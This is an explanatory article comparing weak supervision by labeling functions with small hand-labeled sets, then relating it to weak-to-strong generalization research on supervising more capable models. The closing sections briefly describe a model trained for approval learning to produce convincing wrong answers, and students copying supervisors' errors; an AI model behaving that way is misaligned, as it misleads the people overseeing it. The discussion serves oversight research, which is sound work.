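Someone still has to read private records to test the end model, and each hospital or company needs its own test set. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Stronger Than You Think* that weak supervision's practical value is hard to benchmark because results depend on many choices, from the data sources to the end model. A gain at Google or Stanford may therefore not carry over to another team's labeling functions.

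## Weak supervision compared with a small set of clean labels

A weakly supervised project needs hand-labeled examples to test the end model, and many published methods also use some to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A team could instead train a classifier directly on those labels. If that classifier is better than the end model, it hardly matters that the end model beat its labeling functions.

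Zhu and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and tested it on eight datasets from WRENCH. Some of the benchmark's validation sets are large, with 12,000 clean examples for AG News and 2,500 for IMDb. RoBERTa models trained only on the validation sets beat every weakly supervised method in almost all cases, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Validation with and without clean labels

Zhu and colleagues then checked whether weak supervision works without clean validation labels. They trained RoBERTa with five methods:

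- Plain fine-tuning treats the pseudolabels as correct.
- L2R weights the training examples so that the model does as well as possible on the validation set.
- MLC trains a second model to correct the pseudolabels.
- BOND and COSINE are both forms of self-training.

They chose settings and stopping times in three ways: with clean validation labels, with labels that the rules gave the validation examples, and with no validation data at all. In the last case they picked five combinations of settings at random. (L2R and MLC can't run without validation data.) They measured each method by its relative gain,

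(end model's score − weak labels' score) / weak labels' score.

All five methods beat the weak labels when their settings were chosen using clean validation labels. When the validation labels came from the rules instead, the methods barely beat the weak labels, and the chosen settings were no better than random ones. This is unsurprising, because a model that copies the rules scores well on labels the rules produced.

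On some datasets, the majority-vote baseline was harder to beat than it looks. Zhu and colleagues report 81.2% accuracy for majority vote on AG News, but the rules cover only 69% of examples, so the figure almost certainly excludes the uncovered ones. With random guesses on those, majority vote would be right on about 64% of the whole test set. An end model that scored 81% on the whole test set would therefore show no gain in this comparison, even though it had learned to classify the uncovered examples. SemEval and the two name-tagging datasets, CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes, don't have this problem because their coverage is 100%.

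### Where direct training catches up

In most cases, a handful of validation examples was enough for the end model to beat the weak labels. The benefit leveled off at about 30 examples per class, or 200 sentences for name tagging.

Small clean sets are also enough to train on. Zhu and colleagues compared COSINE, which used the clean examples only for validation, with RoBERTa trained directly on the same examples. COSINE did better with fewer than five examples per class. With 10 per class, direct training with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, did better on three of the four text classification tasks. On the two relation-extraction tasks, direct training often needed 10 to 20 examples per class to outperform COSINE.

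On AG News, the exception among the text tasks, COSINE still led LoRA by about a point with 20 examples per class, though another method that trains a few added weights beat COSINE. For name tagging, direct training overtook COSINE with 50 sentences on CoNLL-03 and 400 on OntoNotes. Those 400 sentences are 0.3% of the number COSINE trained on.

Direct training used fixed settings and always ran for 6,000 steps, so it needed no validation labels. However, Zhu and colleagues tried four versions of it, and the best one varied by dataset. A team with 10 labels per class couldn't reliably tell which version to use, so the published crossing points slightly favor direct training.

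### Training on pseudolabels first and clean labels last

A team with both weak and clean labels can train on both. Zhu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on the pseudolabels and then on the clean labels did about as well as, or better than, COSINE or L2R followed by the same fine-tuning on clean labels. COSINE and L2R take far more computing time, so a new method has to beat this simpler baseline.

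Zhang and colleagues replied to the objection in *Stronger Than You Think*, where they repeated these experiments on six datasets. The table gives the accuracy in the repeated experiments. The methods in the "pseudolabels" columns use the clean labels only to decide when to stop training.

| Dataset | 5 per class: clean only | 5 per class: pseudolabels | 5 per class: both | 50 per class: clean only | 50 per class: pseudolabels | 50 per class: both |
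|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| TREC | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| SemEval | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |

With five clean labels per class, training on both weak and clean labels beat training on clean labels alone by an average of 14 points. With 50 per class, the average lead was 1.7 points, and most of it came from SemEval, whose validation set is too small to supply 50 per class. Zhu and colleagues reported a gain of less than 1% on six of their eight datasets with this many clean labels. They added that writing rules takes someone who knows the subject and can program, so labeling a few hundred examples may be faster and cheaper.

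The second stage can also do harm. On AG News and IMDb, five clean labels per class were more useful for deciding when to stop training than for further training.

### Crossover points in BoxWRENCH

Zhang and colleagues argue that the older benchmarks are too easy. Most have only a few classes, of similar size, and many require no special knowledge. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has more classes, rarer classes and more specialized text.

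One way to compare the methods is by the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which a model trained on those labels alone catches up with weak supervision. In this comparison, weak supervision gets the same clean labels and uses them either for early stopping or for a second stage of training, whichever works better. A high crossover point means that the rules remain useful until many examples have been labeled by hand.

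The crossover point was below 200 labels on four of six older datasets, but above 1,000 on two new ones, Banking77 (customers' questions to a bank, in 77 categories) and Amazon31 (product reviews, in 31 categories). On Claude9, which has eight types of unfair clause in terms-of-service documents plus a class for everything else, direct training still trailed weak supervision after using all 200 clean labels.

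The table compares direct training with pseudolabels followed by clean labels. The scores are accuracy, except for Claude9, where they are macro-averaged F1.

| Dataset | Clean labels | Clean only | Pseudolabels, then clean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 62 | 23.6 | 56.5 | +32.9 |
| Banking77 | 125 | 37.8 | 66.7 | +28.9 |
| Banking77 | 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 | +18.1 |
| Banking77 | 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 | +7.0 |
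| Banking77 | 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 | +1.6 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 66.0 | 68.5 | +2.5 |
| Amazon31 | 1,451 | 73.6 | 74.3 | +0.7 |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 | +0.2 |
| Claude9 | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 | +18.0 |
| Claude9 | 100 | 25.3 | 48.3 | +23.0 |
| Claude9 | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 | +23.5 |

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Zhu and colleagues count clean labels per class and the BoxWRENCH paper counts them in total. Banking77 has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels are only about 13 per class. This is largely why weak supervision keeps its advantage there up to a larger total number of clean labels.

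A crossover point also doesn't show how large the lead was before it. On Amazon31, weak supervision was still ahead of training on 5,805 clean labels, but only by 0.2 points, which few teams would consider worth the work of writing and maintaining rules.

Claude9 is the best case for weak supervision. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so 200 random sentences contain fewer than 20 unfair clauses, spread over eight types. Rules can find many more examples of the rare types in the unlabeled text. The advantage barely shows in accuracy, which was 91.4% with the rules and 91.3% without them. The paper's text puts the remaining gap at 5%, but its table gives 23.5 points of F1. A team could also use the same rules to find likely unfair clauses and label those by hand. This might improve direct training a great deal, but the comparison doesn't include it.

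### Clean labels used to write the rules

The BoxWRENCH crossover points in the table don't include the clean labels people used to write the rules. The rule writers read 250 labeled training examples for Banking77, 250 for Amazon31, and 24 for Claude9.

On Banking77, the rules plus 250 clean labels reached 75.2%. Writing the rules used another 250 examples, and direct training on 500 labels also reached 75.2%. With 500 clean labels, or 750 examples in total, the rules lead by perhaps two points, based on a direct-training score estimated from neighboring entries in the table. Counting the 250 examples removes most of the lead on Amazon31 but hardly changes it on Claude9.

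A team could recover some of this value by reusing the same 250 examples in the final stage of training, though they would probably help less than fresh ones. Rules tend to be right on the examples used to write them, and Zhu and colleagues found that clean examples help less when most of them agree with the rules.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote many of the rules themselves, including those for Claude9, which a co-author studying law wrote. They had a reason to write good rules, and nobody was trying equally hard to improve direct training. They also changed the Amazon31 task itself by merging overlapping categories, which left 31. The Amazon data are no longer public, so that result is hard to check. However, they did little tuning of the weakly supervised models, and more tuning might have raised those models' scores.

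### Better rules and other languages

The quality of the rules can move the crossover point. For ChemProt, Zhang and colleagues rewrote existing keyword rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. The old rule for "not" also matched "notable", so they made it match whole words only. They removed a rule for "induce" because the word was too general, and changed seven others to account for the distance between the chemical and the protein in the sentence.

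Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but accuracy on covered examples rose from 55% to 63%. Measured by F1, the crossover point moved from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600. The gain in accuracy was smaller. With 401 clean labels, the new rules gave a lead of 4.2 points over direct training, but with 803 the lead was only half a point. (Another table in the paper has direct training stuck near 61% however many labels it receives. That is probably a mistake, since the main results give 81.6% with 1,607 labels.)

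Rules written for one language can also help label text in another. The MASSIVE dataset contains the same requests to a voice assistant in 52 languages. Zhang and colleagues translated the Chinese and Japanese requests into English, ran the existing English rules on the translations, and trained Chinese and Japanese end models on the resulting labels. The crossover point was above 1,000 clean labels in both languages.

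For Norwegian, they assumed that only a fifth of the requests were available. They replaced the rest with English requests translated into Norwegian, keeping the labels from the English rules. The crossover point was above 1,500.

Real users in different countries would not make identical requests, so these results are optimistic. Zhang and colleagues' method outperformed an English model that received translated test requests. But hand-labeled English examples can also be translated and used to train a Chinese or Japanese model. They didn't try this, and it would be a fairer test of whether rules are easier to reuse than labels.

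### Equal time in Snorkel's user study

None of these comparisons includes the time it takes to write rules. Snorkel's developers accounted for that time in a 2017 study of 14 researchers with little or no experience of the system. The participants spent a seven-hour day learning Snorkel and writing rules for the Spouses task, with about two and a half hours for the writing itself. The developers compared the resulting models with models trained on seven hours' worth of crowd workers' labels, or about 2,500 labels at the workers' average of ten seconds each.

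The participants' end models had an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the models trained on hand labels. Eight participants' models matched or beat those trained on hand labels. F1 ranged from 12.0 to 48.7 for the participants' models and from 11.7 to 29.5 for the models trained on hand labels.

This is good evidence that beginners can write useful rules in a day, but the result may not hold with current models. The end model was an LSTM without the extensive pretraining that lets RoBERTa learn from a few dozen examples. Only about 8% of the candidate pairs were married couples, so 2,500 labels would include roughly 200 positives, which is very few for an LSTM. Scores also varied widely, so a team can't assume its own rules will score near the average.

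### A budget example

A crossover point treats the rules as free, since it compares two models with the same number of clean labels. If the rules still have to be written, they save time only if

rule-writing time < (clean labels saved) × (time per label).

On Banking77, direct training needed 500 clean labels to reach 75.2%, and with the rules it needed only 250. The rules therefore saved 250 labels, not counting those used to write them. At ten seconds per label, the saving is 42 minutes, and nobody could write Banking77's 209 rules in that time. At two minutes per label, it is 8.3 hours, which might be enough time to write them.

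Suppose an expert has 12 hours for a task where the scores follow the Banking77 results. The expert can label the whole time, or write rules first and label with the time left. Any labeled examples the expert reads while writing rules count among the clean labels. The accuracies in the table are estimates, linearly interpolated between the measured scores.

| Time per label | 12 hours of labeling | 8 hours of rules, 4 of labeling | 4 hours of rules, 8 of labeling |
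|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 720 labels, 79% | 240 labels, 75% | 480 labels, 82% |
| 2 minutes | 360 labels, 65% | 120 labels, 66% | 240 labels, 75% |
| 4 minutes | 180 labels, 46% | 60 labels, 56% | 120 labels, 66% |

All of these plans stay below the crossover point of 1,000 labels, but writing rules isn't always the better choice. If a label takes one minute and the rules take eight hours, the expert gets better results by labeling the whole time. If the rules take only four hours, they are worth writing in every row. At ten seconds per label, 12 hours would yield 4,320 clean labels, far more than the 1,000 at which the rules' advantage had already shrunk to 1.6 points.

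Rules make the most sense when each label takes a specialist several minutes, when the rules already exist, or when the team expects to redefine its classes and relabel the data. For short texts that anyone can judge, labeling a few hundred examples first is usually safer. Those examples are still useful if the team later writes rules.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how to divide a fixed budget when weak labels cost a tenth as much as clean ones. A small language model produced the weak labels, and a larger model trained first on those and then on the clean labels. When the budget could buy 65 clean labels, buying only weak ones worked best. At 257, the best mix was about 90% weak labels, which used roughly half the budget. The best share of weak labels fell to about 30% at 1,025 and to zero at 4,097.

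Rules have different costs, because a finished rule can label a million examples for almost nothing. The budget also did not include the 8,000 clean labels used to train the small model on its task. But the same pattern appears in the rule-based comparisons, where pseudolabels help less as clean labels become affordable.

### Comparisons that include language models

Prompting a language model is a third option besides rules and hand labels, and it may need no training labels. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) measures how many clean labels BERT or RoBERTa needs to outperform prompted models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. On AG News, 40 labels were enough to beat the best model prompted without examples, and 300 were enough to beat the best one prompted with examples. On TREC, the figures were 30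 and 250.

Tasks with two classes needed many more labels. For classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the figures were 350 and 9,000. None of the paper's four two-class tasks came close to the break-even point of 100 labels given in its title. Allowing for random variation in the choice of examples and the training run typically doubled or tripled the requirement, and a stronger language model would presumably raise it further.

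Judging by these figures, a language model can be much harder to beat than weak supervision. Zhu and colleagues needed about 20 clean labels to beat COSINE on IMDb, though that dataset uses whole film reviews instead of sentences. They also mention that another group's prompted language model had already reached 85.9% on AG News with four labeled examples in total, while COSINE needed 20 validation labels to reach 84.2%.

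Rules did better against language models in a study of search queries. *In a Few Words* (Alexander and de Vries, 2025) used Snorkel rules to classify whether a user wants information, a particular website or a service such as a download. On 1,000 hand-labeled queries, the rules had an F1 of 74.3, compared with 69.3 for the best Llama 3.1 70B prompt. Adding five labeled examples per class to the prompt lowered the model's F1 to 63.1. Queries average only about three words, so the language model has little context.

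In the same study, Alexander and de Vries trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the rules' labels. Its F1 was 76.9, which is 2.6 points above the rules. Recall rose from 70.1% to 81.3%, but precision fell from 86.5% to 74.3%. Alexander and de Vries prefer the rules, which run in minutes on an ordinary processor, while the end model needed nearly 12 hours on a high-end GPU. They don't report results for a model trained on clean labels.

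On longer, more subjective texts, labels from a current language model beat human labels because there were far more of them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for nearly 26,000 comments, which cost $28, outperformed those trained on crowd workers' labels for 3,800 comments, which cost $316.

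The advantage appeared when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the crowd workers, first whether a comment was about immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed the group negatively. There was no such advantage when the prompt combined them into a single question. The human labels were also far from clean, because each training comment had only one annotator and annotators often disagreed. Hakimi and colleagues still needed human labels for 1,200 validation and test comments, most of them from at least three annotators.

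More careful human labels did better in the cybersecurity study by Kurniawan and colleagues, which had two experts label each post and kept only the posts they agreed on. Adding Llama's labels to the experts' lowered the end models' average F1 from 94.7 to 93.8, and three of the four models got worse. The human labels made up only 12% of the mixture. Training on Llama's labels first and the experts' labels last might have avoided the drop, but none of the published runs used that order.

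## Labeling functions as a test case for weak-to-strong generalization

Every comparison with clean labels assumes that somebody can produce them, and for some future tasks perhaps nobody could. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, human reviewers may be unable to tell whether it is safe. Yet developers train assistants largely on people's judgments of their answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studies whether people could still supervise models more capable than themselves.

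Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a substitute problem in which a small language model supervises a large one. They hoped the large model had already learned how to do the task in pretraining, so that even flawed labels would be enough to show it which task they wanted.

### The 2023 experiment

The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels and have it label new examples.
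2. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train the same large model on true labels, to find the best score it could reach (the ceiling).

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on true labels.

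A high PGR can come from a small gain. When Xia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on GPT-3.5's labels, it beat those labels by 2.2 points on DBpedia and 1.8 points on RCT. The PGR is 0.65 for DBpedia but only 0.10 for RCT, because the ceiling was 3.4 points above GPT-3.5 on DBpedia and 18.6 points above it on RCT.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The table gives the PGR for ordinary training on the supervisor's labels, along with the change that helped most on each task.

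| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the models were close in size | a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next |
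| Predicting which of several answers people prefer | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | extra training on the text of the answers, without the ratings |

The confidence reward applies even when the student's prediction contradicts the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

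The third task matters most for the original question because developers use such preference predictors to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded from the low PGR on this task that ordinary training on human judgments would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

### What followed

Later results vary widely. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a student with four billion on a preference task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed almost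 the whole gap, with a PGR of 0.97.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, is essentially a label model for a single labeler. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples, combines this with the student's initial predictions using Bayes' rule, and repeats the estimate after training the student. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's representation. It judges fit partly by checking whether neighboring examples have the same label, much as the cut statistic does.

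The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Their search therefore relied on true labels, much as choosing settings in weak supervision relies on clean validation labels. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. But when Wen and colleagues tried the label-model method on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

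### Matching the parts

Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special case of learning from unreliable labels and cite Snorkel as related work. The main parts correspond as follows.

| Programmatic weak supervision | The 2023 experiment |
|---|---|
| Labeling functions, merged by a label model | Small language model trained on true labels |
| Pseudolabel | Small model's prediction |
| Abstention | Low-confidence prediction |
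| End model | Large student |
| End model trained on clean labels | Ceiling |

Labeling functions differ most from small models in that they can abstain, whereas a small model labels every example, even if the label is hardly better than a guess. This changes what the PGR measures. If coin flips replace the abstentions, the two film-review rules are right on about 52% of reviews. The SentenceBERT classifier reaches 81.8% with pseudolabels and 89.4% with clean labels, so the PGR is about 0.8, and nearly all of it comes from reviews on which neither rule voted. In the 2023 experiment every example had a label, so the whole gain came from correcting labels.

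A team can make a small model abstain by dropping its least confident labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) instead trains a classifier to recognize questions that the student can already answer, and uses the student's own answers for those. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts which labels are correct from the supervisor's internal activity, and reports results close to those from true labels. That method has no direct counterpart for keyword rules, which have no internal activity.

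### What rules make easier to study

Burns and colleagues found that the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it had seen all the training data once. On the language datasets, using true labels instead of the supervisor's to decide when to stop training raised the PGR by about 0.10. Zhu and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they trained RoBERTa on labels from rules.

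Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues also ran initial experiments with artificial errors, in which the student outperformed its supervisor by more when the errors were harder to imitate. They left open how different kinds of errors affect the result.

Labeling functions suit that question well. Anyone can read the "incredible" rule and see why it mislabels review 3, whereas it is hard to predict which mistakes a small language model will make. A researcher can add rules to raise coverage, copy a rule to create correlated errors, or retrain without a rule to see whether it caused a mistake. WRENCH alone has 22 datasets with rules and true labels, and most of the experiments need far less computing power than training a large language model.

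### Overlap density

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala tested one explanation in both settings. They distinguish easy patterns, which the supervisor can use, from hard ones, which only the student can use. In the film example, "incredible" is an easy pattern and "I will gladly watch again" is a hard one. The rule labels a review that contains both, and the student can learn from that review that the longer phrase is a good sign. It can then classify review 5, which contains only the longer phrase. From a review that contains only "incredible", the student learns nothing beyond the rule.

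Overlap density is the share of examples with both patterns. According to this explanation, the number of overlapping examples limits how well the student learns the hard pattern, however large the rest of the training set is.

Shin and colleagues derive an error bound from the expansion theory of Lang and colleagues. Suppose 100 examples have only the hard pattern, and the supervisor mislabels 40 of them. Suppose also that the student uses what it learned from overlapping examples to get at least 29 of those 40 right, which leaves at most 11 wrong. If the student disagrees with 35 of the supervisor's 100 labels, at most six of those disagreements can be new mistakes. The student is therefore wrong on at most 17 examples, compared with the supervisor's 40.

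Real examples don't come marked as easy or hard. Shin and colleagues estimate the groups without true labels:

- Examples on which the supervisor has low confidence count as hard-only.
- Of the others, those that closely resemble some hard-only example in a neural network's representation count as overlapping.
- The rest count as easy-only.

For each dataset, they then built equal-sized training sets in which the share of overlapping examples ranged from 0% to 100%. On 19 language datasets, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised Llama 3 8B, with training limited to a linear classifier on Llama's representation. On nine WRENCH datasets, Snorkel's label model supervised a four-layer neural network.

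In both settings the student generally became more accurate as the share of overlapping examples rose, but the size of the gain varied. On some datasets the student stayed below its supervisor, which Shin and colleagues attribute to too few overlapping examples or to errors in detecting them. On others it roughly matched the supervisor or came close to the ceiling. The pattern was noisier when they replaced the neural network with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They show the results as curves and don't measure the overall relation between overlap and accuracy, so it is hard to say whether it is stronger for language models or for rules.

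The results on real data could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the student trained on more accurate labels. In eight of the nine WRENCH datasets, at least three-quarters of the examples outside the overlapping group were hard-only, and on CDR 94% were. Raising the share of overlapping examples therefore mostly replaced doubtful labels with confident ones. That would help the student even if overlap didn't matter, just as discarding doubtful pseudolabels helped in the experiments of Li, Zhang and colleagues.

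Simulated data give better evidence that overlap itself helps. Adding overlapping examples improved the student on hard-only examples, but adding easy-only examples did not, even though their labels are also accurate. A useful next step would be to vary the overlap in real data while holding label accuracy fixed, which is possible on WRENCH because the true labels are known.

If the explanation is right, a team may gain more by choosing which unlabeled data to collect than by changing its training method. Shin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that samples more from whichever source seems to have more overlap. It beat random sampling on some datasets but not all.

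### Where the comparison breaks down

The person who wrote the "incredible" rule would know at once that review 3 is negative. The rule is wrong because it is crude, while a person supervising a superhuman model might be wrong because they don't know the answer. Rules can therefore imitate flawed labels but not a supervisor's ignorance. Some rules even use information that the end model doesn't get, such as a radiologist's report, so calling them "weak" is misleading.

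Future models will probably have learned from huge amounts of human writing how people think and where they go wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that such models may easily imitate their human supervisors' mistakes, which would make the results of their 2023 experiment too optimistic. The supervisors in that experiment were small models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as their students. Keyword rules share nothing with the end model, but they may be a better test of this problem, since an end model can often easily detect a single word and so imitate the rule's mistakes.

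People can believe a convincing wrong answer, and a model trained to win their approval may learn to produce such answers. This problem doesn't arise in programmatic weak supervision or in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, because the labels are fixed before the student trains. A labeling function also doesn't reason about an answer, so a persuasive argument can't change its vote. Burns and colleagues trained preference predictors but did not go on to train an assistant with them.

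**Checkable tasks.** People can easily tell whether a film review is positive, and researchers usually have clean labels both for choosing settings and for computing the final score. The 2023 experiment has a similar weakness. Burns and colleagues checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language datasets. Their students had probably also been trained on human discussions of similar tasks during pretraining. In one image experiment, they avoided part of this problem by using a student that had never seen class labels, and it still did much better than its supervisor, an older image classifier.

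### Theories of model teachers

Several theories from 2026 explain how a student can outperform a supervisor that is a trained model. Each theory applies to supervision by rules only if it doesn't depend on how the supervisor was trained.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The teacher makes mistakes because it has too few neurons. A much wider student learns the main pattern first and the teacher's mistakes later, so stopping training early leaves out many of the mistakes. If training never stops, the student copies the teacher. At best, the student's error is about the square of the teacher's. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01.

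The advice to stop early fits what Zhu and colleagues saw with rules. The squared error probably doesn't carry over, because it requires the student to learn most of the teacher's mistakes slowly, and an end model may learn a trigger word almost immediately.

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student can beat its teacher without early stopping or regularization, even when both are the same kind of linear model. A student with fewer pseudolabeled examples than parameters can reproduce only part of what the teacher learned. It can beat the teacher when it has enough examples to learn the real pattern but too few to also pick up the teacher's noise. When the student also has more random features than the teacher, this filtering depends on whichever is scarcer, examples or features.

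A small training set could similarly keep an end model from learning a rule's rare mistakes. But the noise in this theory comes from fitting the teacher to a limited sample, and nobody fits a keyword rule that way. The prediction is easy to test by training end models on larger and larger sets labeled by the same rules. Apple's scores kept rising as its training sets grew. That result doesn't refute the theory, because Apple's models were very different from those in the theory, but it gives teams little reason to hold back unlabeled data.

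Two other theories depend even more on a trained teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can shrink faster than its teacher's as data grows, but only if the teacher was badly tuned. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the student filters out random noise from the teacher's training. Hand-written rules aren't trained, so they have no tuning to get wrong and no training noise to filter out. These theories might apply to learned labeling functions, such as EXPONA's small classifiers.

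Li and Cai's analysis and the expansion theorems both apply directly to rules, because neither requires an assumption about how a supervisor's errors arose.

### Drawing conclusions about human supervisors

Human judgments also contain systematic errors, and a student trained on them can learn either the intended task or the errors. Rules are useful for studying which one it learns because researchers know what the rules get wrong. If a training method can't keep an end model from copying a simple, known mistake, there is little reason to trust it with human mistakes that nobody has identified.

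Success with rules is much weaker evidence. It often depends on clean labels that a human supervisor of a superhuman model wouldn't have, and much of the success comes from examples the rules never labeled. Even among language models, a method that worked well on small ones gave no clear gain on a larger one. The difference between keyword rules and people is bigger, so we shouldn't use a PGR measured with rules to forecast how well people could supervise a superhuman model.

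A more direct test would compare rules with people on the same task. Burns and colleagues suggest using third graders as the weak supervisors. Researchers could train one student model on the children's labels and another on labels from rules with the same coverage and accuracy, keeping the true labels hidden until both models were trained. If the first model copied more of its supervisors' mistakes than the second, experiments with rules would overestimate how well human supervision works.
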